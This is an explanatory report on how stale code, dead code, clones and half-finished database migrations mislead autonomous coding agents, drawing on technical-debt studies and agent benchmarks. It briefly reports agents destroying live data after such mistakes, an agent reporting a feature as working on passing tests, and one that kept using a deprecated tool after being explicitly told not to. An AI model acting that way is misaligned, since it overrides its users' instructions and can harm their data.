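# Stale Artifacts and Schema Migrations as Hazards for Autonomous Software Agents

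## What are stale artifacts and unfinished migrations, and how does an agent meet them?

A stale artifact is a file, directory, comment, instruction or record that was once correct but no longer matches the system it describes or belonged to. Working codebases contain many of them. Some come from neglect, and others from unfinished migrations. An unfinished migration is a planned move from an old design to a new one that has stopped or is still under way, so the codebase contains both.

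Human programmers have long put up with these leftovers, largely because someone on the team remembered which parts to ignore. A coding agent usually starts without that memory. It is a language model that searches, reads and edits a codebase and runs commands in a loop, with little or no human input between steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples. An agent that thinks a leftover is still in use may repair code that nothing runs or follow a rule the team dropped last year, and agents have destroyed live data after such mistakes.

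### The kinds of leftover

| Leftover | Example |
|---|---|
| Dead code: code still in the repository that no running path reaches, or whose result nothing uses | A function `send_fax()` that no other code has called since the company gave up its fax line |
| Deprecated directory: one the team intends to retire | `api_v1/`, which still compiles, although every customer request now goes to `api_v2/` |
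| Duplicate implementation (a code clone, if the two pieces are identical or nearly so) | Two functions that format dates, only one of which received last year's time-zone fix |
| Outdated comment or instruction file | An `AGENTS.md` with the line "run the tests with `make test`" in a project that has since moved to another command |
| Old migration folder | `db/migrate_old/`, full of commands for a database product that the team has replaced |
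| Old state file | A Terraform state file on a laptop that lists three servers, two of which no longer exist |

Terraform, in the last row, is a program that creates servers and other cloud resources from configuration files. Its state file records the live resources it manages.

In most of these cases, the artifact stayed the same while its surroundings changed. The text may look as good as when it was written, so a reader has to look elsewhere to find the authoritative copy, the version that should decide a question such as what runs now or what new code should follow.

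Labels don't reliably show whether something is still needed. Meta (2026) describes one of its large data pipelines, in which dozens of enum values (named constants from a fixed list) are marked "deprecated" but must never be removed, because removing them would break compatibility with the existing data format and so break the pipeline. Conversely, a directory with an ordinary name and no warning in it may have been unused for years.

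Migration folders can mislead even when they are well kept. A schema migration is a change to the structure of a database (its tables, columns and constraints), usually written as an ordered file of commands. *Rethinking Database Migrations* (Hartington and Madden, 2026) shows a typical folder of six such files, the first of which creates a table of users in March 2024 and the last of which drops some legacy sessions in December. A program called a migration runner executes each file once, in order. Every file was correct when it ran, but the present schema is the combined result of all six, and no single file describes it. A table that the team deleted long ago therefore still appears in the folder, as GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations* points out to its developers. Someone who opens only the file that created the table will think it still exists.

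### Debt and drift

Software engineers call most of these leftovers technical debt, meaning shortcuts or neglected repairs that make later work harder until someone fixes them. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in a 1992 report on WyCash, a portfolio management system, according to his list of *Papers, Talks and Position Statements*. He meant immature code that a team ships to learn from, and he thought a little of this debt was useful if the team promptly rewrote the code. The term has since broadened, and *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, applies it to shortcuts well beyond first-time code and notes that not all the reasons for taking them are bad.

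The principal of a technical debt is the work of the repair, and the interest is the extra effort everyone spends until the repair is done. For a half-finished rename, the principal might be three days of work to complete the move and delete the old version. The interest is the 15 minutes each later reader spends finding out which version is live, plus the bugs introduced by those who guess. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes an OpenAI product whose roughly one million lines of code were all written by Codex, and compares technical debt there to a high-interest loan that a team should nearly always pay down in small, steady amounts.

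Drift is a difference between a live system and the files that should describe it. An administrator causes drift by adding a column by hand during an outage and never writing a migration for it. Hartington and Madden describe a more ordinary cause. A developer tries a migration on a local database, adjusts the file and tries again. By the end, the local database has a slightly different structure from the production one, and the migration that worked locally fails elsewhere. A conventional migration runner offers little protection because it executes the commands without checking the migration author's assumptions about the database. Reading the repository won't reveal drift either, because the live system is outside it.

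### Why a safe migration needs two versions for a while

Teams often keep two versions side by side as a precaution. Suppose a web application has a table `users` with a column `name`, and the team wants to rename it `full_name`. SQL, the usual database language, has a one-line command for this, but running it on a busy system causes an outage. Barnett explains in *Backward compatible database changes* that application code and database schema cannot deploy atomically, that is, in a single all-or-nothing step. Whichever deploys first, the application produces errors until the other catches up. On a large table, the accompanying data work can also take hours, or more than a day. In GitLab's software, each running process caches a table's list of columns when it starts, so it can keep querying a column that has been removed. GitLab therefore spreads the removal of a single column over three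 releases.

The usual solution is the expand-and-contract pattern, also known as parallel change, which Packt's *Parallel Change (Or Expand, Migrate, and Contract)* traces to a 2010 talk by Joshua Kerievsky. The team first makes the schema larger, so that old and new can coexist, then moves everything across, and only then makes it smaller again. Microsoft's *Advocating for Uptime* (2026) goes through six phases for a column that has to become a first name and a last name. The plain rename to `full_name` follows the same course:

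| Step | Code writes | Code reads | The data afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add `full_name` | `name` | `name` | `full_name` is empty in every row |
| 2. Write to both columns | both | `name` | `full_name` has values only in rows saved since this step |
| 3. Backfill the old rows | both | `name` | the two columns agree everywhere |
| 4. Switch reads | both | `full_name` | the two columns agree everywhere |
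| 5. Stop writing `name` | `full_name` | `full_name` | `name` falls behind |
| 6. Drop `name` | `full_name` | `full_name` | one column remains |

In step 1 the new column has to accept NULL, the database's marker for "no value", because existing rows have nothing to put in it. The backfill in step 3 copies the old values across:

```sql
UPDATE users SET full_name = name WHERE full_name IS NULL;
```

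Microsoft recommends running this update in batches on a large table, with 1,000 rows per batch in its example, so that it does not lock the table and block ordinary traffic.

Prisma, which makes database tools, gives differing advice on whether the backfill has to wait for the double writing. Its general guide allows either order. Its *Ship risky schema changes without a shared staging database* is stricter and starts the backfill only when no running version of the program still writes the old column alone. The stricter rule seems safer for a rename, because if an old process saves a changed name after the backfill has passed that row, `full_name` keeps the earlier value and nothing corrects it.

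Step 4 takes patience because the application is rarely the only reader of the old column. Reports, scheduled jobs, exports and notebooks may also query `name`, and Microsoft advises monitoring the database's record of recent queries before declaring the column obsolete. After step 5, the old column is what Microsoft calls "stale by design". It stays in place for a time so that any forgotten readers can be found before the last step, which is irreversible.

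The columns in `users` stay the same from the end of step 1 until step 6. Someone who looks only at the schema sees `name` and `full_name` but cannot tell whether the new column is empty, partly filled or the only one up to date.

### When the work stops after the second step

Migrations stall for ordinary reasons, such as an engineer changing teams or a deadline arriving. Even a migration that is going well can stay half-finished for a long time. GitLab warns developers who rename a column in a large table to think carefully about the state between the first migration and the cleanup, because the system may stay in it for a significant time. Prisma calls the safe migration pattern "well known and rarely practiced".

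Say the `full_name` work stops after step 2. The code then looks like this:

```python
def save_name(user, value):
    user.name = value
    user.full_name = value    # new column, see migration 014

def greeting(user):
    return "Dear " + user.name
```

And the table looks like this:

| id | name | full_name | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada Obi | NULL | joined before step 2 |
| 2 | Ben Cole | NULL | joined before step 2 |
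| 3 | Chen Wei | Chen Wei | joined after step 2 |
| 4 | Dora Lind | Dora Lind | joined before, changed her name after |

The agent then receives a request for a "display name" feature that shows each user's name on the profile page and lets the user edit it. Several ways to implement this look reasonable but are wrong.

If the page shows `full_name`, the column with the newer and more descriptive label, Ada and Ben get a blank heading. The automated tests may well still pass, because a test typically creates its own user through `save_name`, which fills both columns.

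If the form saved only to `full_name`, Ben would see his corrected name on the profile page, but the next email would still use the old one because `greeting` reads `name`.

Saving only to `name`, as code from before the migration did, causes a problem that takes longer to appear. Chen changes his name to Wei Chen, and every page displays it correctly. Months later, someone resumes the migration. The backfill updates only rows where `full_name` is NULL, so it skips Chen's row, which still has his old name in that column. When reads switch to `full_name`, the pages show his old name again.

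The worst edit would be to clean up the table by dropping `name` as the redundant old column. This would delete Ada's and Ben's names, because the table holds no other copy.

The right edit at this stage is to read `name` and save through `save_name`, which writes the value to both columns. A page that reads `full_name` and falls back to `name` when it is empty would also display the correct text, provided that every writer fills both columns, but somebody would have to remove the fallback later. This advice applies only at this stage, because after step 5 a page that reads `name` shows outdated values. "Authoritative" is also ambiguous here, since `name` holds the correct data for current users, while `full_name` is the column the team wanted new code to use.

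### How an agent reads a repository

An agent works on the display-name request in a short cycle. It observes the state of the repository, asks a language model for the next decision, executes a tool and records the result. *TrajMark* (2026), a paper on the records that coding agents leave behind, describes this cycle. *RepoMirage* (2026) classifies the commands in these records as search, read, edit or test.

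Before its first search, the agent loads its instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in which maintainers describe the project and its rules. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex walks once per run from the project's top directory down to the current one, takes at most one instruction file from each directory and joins them in that order, up to a default limit of 32 kibibytes. Guidance from a deeper directory overrides earlier guidance because it comes later in the combined text. Codex selects the files by name, location and size, not by age. Claude Code also loads its CLAUDE.md files at the start of every conversation, and Anthropic notes that the model treats them as context and that the software does not enforce them.

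Then comes the search. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, examined the source code of eleven agent systems in their July 2026 releases. None of the eleven retrieves code with embeddings, the numerical representations of meaning that many document-search products use. They rely on text search, file-name patterns and parsers that pick out the names of functions and classes. Only one, Aider, builds a ranked map of the repository, and it ranks by relevance to the current conversation. For the display-name task, a search for `full_name` might return three lines:

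```
db/migrate/014_add_full_name.sql:1:ALTER TABLE users ADD COLUMN full_name text;
app/users/save.py:3:    user.full_name = value
app/profile_next/page.py:41:    heading = user.full_name
```

The third line is closest to the request, so an agent has good reason to open that file and imitate it. In this invented repository, `profile_next` is a prototype that the team abandoned. The search output shows only a path, a line number and the matching text, not whether the code runs, how old it is or who maintains it. The agent reads the file, edits the real profile page in the same style and runs the tests. They pass, for the reason given above, and the agent reports that the feature works.

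The agent could have gathered better evidence by checking whether any other file imports `profile_next`, or by counting the rows in which `full_name` is empty. Each check takes an extra step, and nothing in the three lines above would prompt one. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command its user could run in the terminal, and it has access to the current branch, uncommitted changes and recent commits. This broad access is also dangerous. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so that the user can undo the change, but Anthropic warns that these snapshots do not cover databases or other remote systems.

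### What a long-serving engineer knows

An engineer who has worked on this application for five years would have handled the request differently, probably without searching. She knows that the accounts team owns `users` and that `profile_next` was the project of a colleague who left. She was in the meeting where the team agreed to leave the rename alone until after an audit. The only traces of this in the repository are a migration file, a double write and a directory whose name suggests a planned replacement. A code owners file, if there is one, would name a team, but that team may no longer exist.

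Lopopolo writes that whatever an agent cannot reach while it runs effectively does not exist for it, including shared documents, chat threads and knowledge in people's heads. He says a decision made in a chat thread is as unknown to the agent as it would be to an employee who joined three months later. Meta's pipeline, which has more than 4,100 files in three programming languages, shows how much can depend on such knowledge. Two of its configuration modes use different field names for the same operation, and swapping the names produces wrong output with no error message. Engineers knew this, but nobody had written it down until Meta set out to document the pipeline for its agents.

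A new employee is in much the same position in the first week, but can ask a colleague and remember the answer. Each Claude Code session starts without the conversation history of earlier ones, so by default the agent has to resolve the same ambiguity again with every task. To reduce this repeated work, Claude Code can save what it has learned to a memory file. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that file, whichever comes first, load at the start of each session. A note there that the `full_name` migration is on hold would have prevented every wrong edit above, but it would be out of date as soon as someone resumed the migration.

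## What does research on technical debt say about leftover and duplicated code?

Most of the evidence on the harm caused by leftover code comes from studies of human developers, not coding agents. Researchers have tried to measure the extra work caused by technical debt, which Cunningham's metaphor calls interest. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Besker and colleagues, which found that developers waste an average of 23% of their time on technical debt. That figure covers debt of every kind. Among studies of particular kinds of leftovers, some found clear harm and others found almost none.

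### Copies that drift apart

When a bug fix reaches only one of two clones, like the time-zone fix mentioned earlier, the bug remains in the other. In *Do Code Clones Matter?*, Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues (2009) investigated how often this happens in working software.

The researchers studied five production systems: three C# programs at the reinsurer Munich Re, a 17-year-old Cobol system at a life insurer, and an open-source Java program. Their detector ignored differences in names and constants. In the C# and Java code, it searched for passages of at least ten statements that differed by no more than five edits. The researchers discarded false matches by hand and showed the remaining mismatched copies to the systems' developers, though for the Cobol system they showed only a sample. The developers said whether each difference was deliberate and, if not, whether it was a fault.

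Of 1,427 groups of cloned code, 724 contained differences that went beyond naming. Most of these were deliberate, but 203 were accidental, and 107 of the accidental ones were faults, or about 15% of the 724. Seventeen of the faults could crash the program or lose data. In one, a programmer had added a check for a missing value to one copy but not to the other, which could still crash. Another 44 faults caused behavior users could see, such as incorrect messages.

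About half of the accidental differences were faults, in software that was in daily use. The study has no proper comparison with ordinary code, because the researchers doubted that developers would be willing to search random lines for bugs. The result is a good reason to check accidental differences between copies, but much weaker evidence that cloned code is buggier than other code.

The Cobol system had unusually few accidental differences, 10% compared with 28% overall. The figure may be low partly because the original developers were unavailable and the researchers counted doubtful cases as deliberate. But the system's maintainers also said that copying was so common in Cobol that they routinely searched for duplicates of any code they worked on.

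### Clones that do little harm

Wagner, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues (2016), in *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults*, found a weaker link between clones and faults in three Java systems at TWT, a German engineering company. They did not ask developers to look for undiscovered faults. They used the version history and the issue tracker to find faults that somebody had already reported. Ten of the 107 groups of mismatched clones had contained one, or 9%. (The paper gives the share as 17%, but its counts produce that figure only if one divides by the 58 faulty clone groups of every type.)

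The developers had also updated most of the copies together. Of the 110 mismatched clones that anyone had modified, 93 changed in the same commit as the other copies in their group. The system where this happened least often, 58% of the time, had seven of the ten faulty groups. Nobody on that project checked for copies when fixing a bug. In the second system, a tool warned programmers about duplicates while they worked, and in the third, the team discussed the consequences of a change before making it. Ten faults and three interviews are too few to establish that awareness of the copies explains the difference, but the pattern fits what the Cobol maintainers said.

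Much of the earlier work that Wagner and colleagues review is also reassuring. Rahman, Bird and Devanbu found that most of the reported bugs in four open-source projects were not associated with clones. Bettenburg and colleagues inspected inconsistent changes to clones by hand and judged that only 1% to 4% of them introduced faults.

Some clones are useful because the copy was meant only as a starting point. Two of the TWT systems hold carbon dioxide emission data. The developers built much of the system for individual car configurations from the code of the system for whole model series. Sharing one implementation could have made both systems harder to change.

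The number of clones in a codebase is a poor guide to risk, because a clone is dangerous when two copies are supposed to stay the same and the person changing one does not know about the other. There is rarely anything in either copy to indicate that the other exists or that the two should match.

### Dead code

Dead code is common. Romano, Vendome and colleagues ran a detector on 35 open-source Java applications and found dead methods (functions belonging to a class) in 32 of them (*A Multi-Study Investigation Into Dead Code*). On average, 16% of an application's methods were dead. Caivano, Cassieri and colleagues followed 23 applications through 1,587 commits (*On the spread and evolution of dead methods in Java desktop applications*, 2023). Dead methods generally lasted a long time, and developers rarely put them back into use.

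Most of these methods had never been used. Caivano and colleagues call such methods "stillborn". One developer whom Romano and colleagues interviewed had just written such code on purpose. While adapting a program to a manufacturer's 2014 and 2015 televisions, he added code for the 2016 models because he expected to need it the next year. Such code isn't strictly a stale artifact, since it never matched the running system, but it can mislead a reader in the same way.

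Romano and colleagues give an example from LaTeXDraw, a drawing program. Its `Dot` class has two methods called `rescaleX` and `rescaleY`. Other drawable objects use methods with these names to change size, so a newcomer who searches for "dot" and "scale" will probably settle on them. But LaTeXDraw calls them only for objects inside a container, and it never puts a dot in a container, so the `Dot` versions never run. The program resizes dots with `setWidth` instead. The two dead methods are also faulty. They move the dot instead of scaling it, so connecting them to the live program would introduce a new bug.

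To measure how dead code affects comprehension, the researchers asked 77 students five questions each about a Java application. Some students received the original code, and others received a version without the dead code.

| Application and students | Lines of code | Share of lines removed as dead | Answers fully correct, dead code removed | Answers fully correct, dead code present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
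| LaTazza, 47 undergraduates | 1,291 | 16% | 68% | 55% |
| aTunes, 19 graduate students | 42,357 | 4% | 51% | 20% |
| aTunes, 11 students at a second university | 42,357 | 4% | 48% | 13% |

Across the three groups, students got 61% of the questions fully right without dead code and 41% with it. They took about the same time in both conditions. The gap was widest in aTunes, the larger program, although dead code made up only 4% of it. Every question about aTunes concerned a dead method or class, so the students had to deal with the misleading code. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

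The evidence that dead code makes programs harder to change is weaker. After the comprehension questions, the 47 LaTazza students made five changes to the program. They got 54% of the changes right without dead code and 53% with it. Dead code may have had little effect because they had already read most of the program by then. Still, students edited dead methods in 14 attempts, and ten of those attempts did not produce a correct solution.

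Only six students tried to change a program they had not studied first, and the researchers ran no statistical test on so small a group. Three of the six had a version with dead code, and two of those three responded to one change request by editing only dead code. Caivano and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, later cite this experiment as showing that dead code makes unfamiliar code harder to maintain. That is plausible, but six participants are too few to establish it.

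Chin and Holmes (2026), in *Put The "Code" Back In "Code Comprehension Study"*, point out that the results of experiments of this type often contradict one another, and they criticize the usual reliance on students, small samples and a single programming language. Romano and colleagues used real applications, but these criticisms still apply to their work.

A field study avoids some of these problems. Eder and colleagues, whose 2012 results Caivano and colleagues summarize, monitored a commercial web application and found that a quarter of its methods never ran. Those methods received 7.6% of all modifications, and 48% of that work was unnecessary, for example because someone later deleted the method. Unnecessary work on unused methods therefore made up about 3.6% of all modifications, a modest waste for a team that mostly knew its own system. The true figure may be somewhat different, because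 a rarely used method can look dead when monitoring lasts only a limited time.

### Comments that outlive their reason

Comments can mislead in a similar way, and developers are slow to remove some of them. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) examines comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut, such as "TODO: fix this properly". In 159 projects built around language models, developers eventually removed 49.1% of these comments, but only 4.2% of those that were the first of their kind in a file.

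These percentages are rough because the researchers used a program to pick out the comments. When they checked a sample of 377 by hand, 44% did not admit any debt. A comment's age also doesn't show whether it is still true, and the only way to find out is to check the code. A note that calls some code a temporary workaround may be accurate five years later, or someone may have fixed the underlying problem and forgotten to remove the note.

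### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, old code caused the trading firm Knight Capital to lose more than $460 million. No AI was involved. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router, SMARS, received large "parent" orders and sent them to the market as smaller "child" orders. It still contained a function that the firm had stopped using. According to a case brief by Feldman, the old code had a feature that stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight had moved this feature to another part of the program and never retested the old code afterwards. The untested code did no harm as long as nothing called it.

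In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace the old function and reused the flag (an on/off setting) that had once activated it. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the servers, and nobody checked. The flag turned on the new feature on the updated servers, but on the remaining server it activated the old function, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled.

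Knight was trying to fill 212 customer orders. Its computers sent more than 4 million orders to the market, and the firm traded more than 397 million shares, according to the SEC statement that Courthouse News quotes. Knight paid another $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the market access rule. The SEC (2013) found that Knight's safeguards were inadequate to prevent the erroneous orders.

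The missed server would probably have been a much smaller problem if Knight had deleted the unused function years earlier or chosen a new flag. Reading the new source code would not have revealed the danger, because the flag had the right meaning there and kept its old meaning only on the server that missed the update. The case shows how easily a firm can keep a dangerous function for years without noticing, though one disaster can't show how often stale code causes serious damage.

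### Does code quality for people also matter to agents?

The studies above all concern people. An agent might not have the same difficulties, because it can read a long file in seconds and doesn't get bored. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues tested one part of this question in August 2026 by measuring the cost of code review.

The study scored code with CodeHealth, a rating from 1 to 10 that the company CodeScene calculates for each file. The rating falls when a file contains problems such as overlong functions, deeply nested conditions or duplicated logic. CodeScene designed it to predict how hard code is for people to maintain. One of the researchers works for CodeScene.

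The sample was 465 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) that coding agents had written for 246 open-source repositories. Four review agents checked each pull request for security, performance, design and logic problems, and a fifth agent tried to fix what they found. The researchers ran the whole process with three language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, and counted the tokens, which are the units of text that models read and write and that providers charge for.

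Size was the main thing to control for, because a larger change costs more to review whatever its quality. In the first pilot, healthy code seemed far cheaper to review, but the healthy pull requests also happened to be small. For the main study, the researchers therefore sampled across nine combinations of code quality and pull-request size. They registered their hypotheses before looking at any results and fitted this model for each language model separately:

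```
log(tokens) = a + b × CodeHealth + c × log(changed lines)
              + language effect + repository effect
```

The coefficient *b* gives the effect of one CodeHealth point when the number of changed lines stays the same. For Sonnet 5 it was −0.036, so one extra point multiplies the expected number of tokens by e^(−0.036), or about 0.965, a reduction of 3.5%. The reduction was 4.8% for Qwen3.6 and 6.1% for DeepSeek. The 95% confidence intervals all excluded zero, though Sonnet 5's only narrowly (0.1% to 6.8%). Depending on the model, a typical healthy pull request, with a score of 9.7, is expected to use 22% to 35% fewer tokens than a typical unhealthy one, with a score of 2.8. The review agents took more turns and read more text on unhealthy code, but they did not write more comments.

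Pull-request size doesn't explain this result, but file size might. The typical file in the unhealthy group had 2,146 lines, against 128 in the healthy group. When the researchers controlled for file size, the CodeHealth effect shrank so much that they could no longer distinguish it from zero for any of the three models. They think poor design has its effect through file size, since badly structured code tends to pile up in long files. That is reasonable, but their data can't rule out the simpler possibility that long files take more work to read even when they are well written.

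The study offers little evidence about stale copies in particular. The researchers predicted that duplicated code would raise the cost of the fixing stage, because an agent would have to find and reconcile several places. They could not confirm this for any of the three models, and the estimate for Sonnet 5 was in the opposite direction. Complex functions and complex conditions did raise the cost of fixing for all three.

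The score also covers only the files that a pull request changes, so it would miss an outdated duplicate in another directory. CodeHealth doesn't measure whether code is still in use, so the abandoned `profile_next` prototype from the earlier example could earn a perfect 10 if its author had written it neatly. The researchers counted tokens but didn't grade the agents' comments or fixes, so an agent that quickly repaired a copy nobody runs would appear in their data only as one that used few tokens.

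## When old and new code sit side by side, which does an agent copy?

An agent adding a feature may reproduce a pattern common in its training data, use a snippet that a search has just returned, or match the code near its edit. During an unfinished migration, these influences may favor different versions. Researchers have mostly studied them one at a time, with different models and tasks, so the percentages they report are not directly comparable.

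### Habits from training data

Language models learn to program from public code written over many years for many releases of the same libraries. Between releases, maintainers change a library's application programming interface (API), the set of functions that other programs can call. They may mark a function as deprecated and later remove it, but the old examples stay online and end up in the training data beside the new ones.

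A model may then write either version. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He et al., 2026) shows five completions of the same unfinished code. One used `torch.norm`, a deprecated function in the machine-learning library PyTorch, one used its replacement, `torch.linalg.norm`, and three used other functions to solve the problem. The researchers also tried to train three small models to stop using deprecated functions. Functions deprecated after a model's training data ended were much harder to suppress than those deprecated earlier, perhaps because the training data contained few examples of anyone replacing them.

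The surrounding code can shift these probabilities a great deal. In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) took real Python functions that called either a deprecated function or its replacement, cut them off just before the call, and had seven models write the next line. The models usually called neither. When they called one of the two, they chose the deprecated one 25% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. That rate was 70% to 90% when the lines above came from code written for the old API, and 9% to 18% when they came from updated code. The models, which included GPT-3.5, are now old.

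Newer models are more accurate about recent releases, but they still mix up versions. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three Python libraries across 29 releases. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 out of 100 on unchanged functions and 86.1 on functions that maintainers had added, changed or removed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4. When asked for a function's parameters in a particular release, models generally gave parameters from some other release in 6% to 14% of answers. Stating the required version in a code-completion task did not measurably improve accuracy, but describing what the missing function does raised it by 10 to 20 percentage points.

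The models in this test had no tools, whereas an agent could have looked up the documentation. Cipollone and colleagues argue that an agent does so only when it recognizes a gap in its knowledge. An outdated call that still runs doesn't reveal that gap.

The failure rate can be far higher when the replacement is recent. Schmid and McDonald (2026), in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, gave Google's models 117 prompts for code that uses the Gemini API. An answer failed if it used one of Google's old software development kits (SDKs), the packages through which programs call the API. Without help, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash each passed 6.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28%. With a short guide to the current SDKs and a tool for fetching the documentation, 3.1 Pro passed at least 95% in every category.

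Telling an agent to use the new tool doesn't always work. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes an agent setting up a project for SharePoint, the company's document-sharing product. Microsoft was preparing a new command-line tool to replace a long-established generator. The agent wrote the old command from memory and kept using it even after being explicitly told to use the new tool, because it concluded that the request was worded imprecisely. Microsoft blames the imbalance between ten years of tutorials on the old tool and about six months of material on its replacement. It adds that a name like "the new CLI" (command-line interface) worsens the problem because it could also describe the old tool. The article gives no failure rates.

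In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven older or smaller models. They gave the models descriptions of 270 library changes, one at a time, and asked for example code. About 75% of the examples adopted the change at least in part, and 43% of those ran. Full documentation raised the share that ran to 66%. Continued use of old functions explains only some of the failures. Among the examples that ignored the change, 16% used the old function, while 42% left out the changed function altogether.

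Models don't always prefer the oldest version, either. Rasyidi and Faiz (2026), in *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*, asked 17 models for code that would run on a named release of Qiskit, a quantum-computing library. The best scores were 72% for a release from April 2023, 51% for one from November 2024 and 85% for one from March 2025. When GPT-5.4, running in Codex, wrote code for the middle release, 25% of it passed on that release and 69% on the newest. Rasyidi and Faiz conclude that GPT-5.4 often wrote newer code than the prompt asked for. Code that ran with a deprecation warning also counted as a failure, which may explain part of the gap.

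All of these tests concern public libraries and tools. Training data is unlikely to contain a company's private helper functions, so an agent working with those depends on what it finds in the repository.

### What one stale snippet does

Some coding tools find relevant code and paste it into the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If the tool's index is out of date, the pasted code may be too. An agent that searches the files directly avoids that problem, but it can still find an abandoned copy of the code.

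In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how old and current code in a prompt affect a model's completions. They found 17 helper functions in five open-source Python projects whose signatures had changed, so a correct call now needed different arguments. For each helper, they asked a model to complete a short piece of code that called it. The prompt contained the current version of the helper, the version from one commit earlier, both, or neither. The snippets had neutral labels, and nothing in the prompt showed which version was current. They then checked whether the model's call matched the new signature or the old one.

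| Version of the helper in the prompt | Old-style calls, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Old-style calls, GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Current only | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Old only | 15 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Both | 4 of 17 | 5 of 17 |

Without a snippet, each model got only one of 17 calls right. The other 16 matched neither signature, because the models had no information about which arguments the helper took. With the current snippet, Qwen got all 17 right and GPT-4.1 mini got 15.

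Given the old snippet, the models stopped guessing and gave a specific wrong answer. The snippet came from the right project, had the right function name and showed a complete list of arguments, so it seemed to supply what the model lacked. For example, the helper `chop_cells` had gone from two arguments to three, and a model that saw only the old version called it with two. Of the 28 old-style calls, 22 left out a new argument in this way, five kept one that the helper no longer accepted, and in the last the model rebuilt the old helper itself. The models failed on mostly the same functions, with 12 of the 17 misleading both.

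The study measured which calls the models wrote, not how confident they were, but a call that matches a real earlier version looks more convincing to a reviewer than a guess. In the projects Weng and colleagues used, running the code would expose many of these errors, since Python stops when a required argument is missing. In an unfinished migration, running the code may not expose them, because the old-style call works if the old helper is still in the repository.

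When the models saw the current snippet alongside the old one, rather than the old one alone, old-style calls fell from 88% to 24% for Qwen and from 76% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini. The order of the snippets made no difference to the totals.

These figures probably overstate the risk for a present-day agent. Both models are small and fairly old. They could not search further or run anything, and the prompt told them to rely on the retrieved code. Weng and colleagues call the old-only result an upper bound. In their earlier pilots, strong models ignored misleading snippets when the task named the intended API. The sample of 17 is too small for a precise estimate, though the difference in results between old and current snippets is too large to be chance.

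### Precedent against default

In a real repository, an agent may see several files that show how the project does things. The most detailed evidence on which of them it follows comes from *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which reports 5,625 trials with four agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and gpt-5.6-sol and gpt-6-sol in Codex.

Most of the trials used a small web application for managing tasks and projects. It had six endpoints (addresses where other programs can send requests), three for tasks and three for projects, each in its own file. The agent had to add a fourth task endpoint, which returns a single task. Six details of the code could each be written in either of two ways and still pass the hidden tests.

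| Detail | What agents chose without examples | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Task identifier | a number, `"id": 1` | a string, `"id": "1"` |
| Field name | `project_id` | `projectId` |
| Response | the bare data | the data inside a `"data"` field |
| Yes/no field | `completed` | `is_completed` |
| Missing task | return a 404 error on the spot | raise an error that a central handler deals with |
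| Priority label | look it up in a dictionary | work through a chain of `if` statements |

The researchers first deleted all six endpoints to see what agents would do without examples. The agents chose the option in the middle column in 359 of 360 trials. The researchers then restored the endpoints and rewrote them all to use the other option. This time the agents followed the existing code instead of their default, again in 359 of 360 trials.

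In the 359 trials that varied the existing code, the task description included an instruction to follow the project's conventions but didn't specify them. This is realistic, since many real projects have the same instruction for contributors. But the trials therefore show how agents carry out an instruction to imitate, not how much they would imitate without one.

The defaults were also mild style preferences. Nothing was wrong with the options the agents gave up, so the result doesn't show that precedent would as easily overcome a habit like the one in Microsoft's SharePoint test.

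### Which precedent wins

In other trials, the existing files contained a mix of opposite options. In some, the researchers put the option under test in some of the task files, which belong to the part of the application that the agent was extending, and kept the opposite option everywhere else. In others, they put the option under test only in the project files. They call projects a "sibling resource" because projects have the same kinds of endpoints as tasks, but the new endpoint doesn't involve projects.

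| Task files with the option | Project files with the option | Trials in which the agent used it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 360 |
| 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 74 of 359 (21%) |
| 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 175 of 360 (49%) |
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 347 of 360 (96%) |
| 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 13 of 360 (4%) |
| 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 359 of 360 (almost 100%) |

When three task files conflicted with three project files, agents almost always followed the task files. They never followed the project files when there were only one or two. Seven of the 13 trials in which agents followed the project files involved the dictionary lookup, which the agents preferred anyway.

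The agents followed the task files despite having seen the project files. Zhu and colleagues checked 45 Sonnet trials in which at least one project file used string identifiers and the task files used numbers. The project files had appeared in the agent's context every time, and in 22 of the transcripts the agent explicitly discussed the conflict but still followed the task files.

Which task files held the examples could matter more than how many there were. When the "create" and "update" files used string identifiers, gpt-6-sol used them in none of 15 trials. When the researchers moved the two examples to the "update" and "list" files, it used them in all 15. Sonnet adopted `projectId` in 11 of 15 trials when the only example was in the "list" file, but in none when there were two examples in the other files. Placement had no clear effect on Opus in the one case tested.

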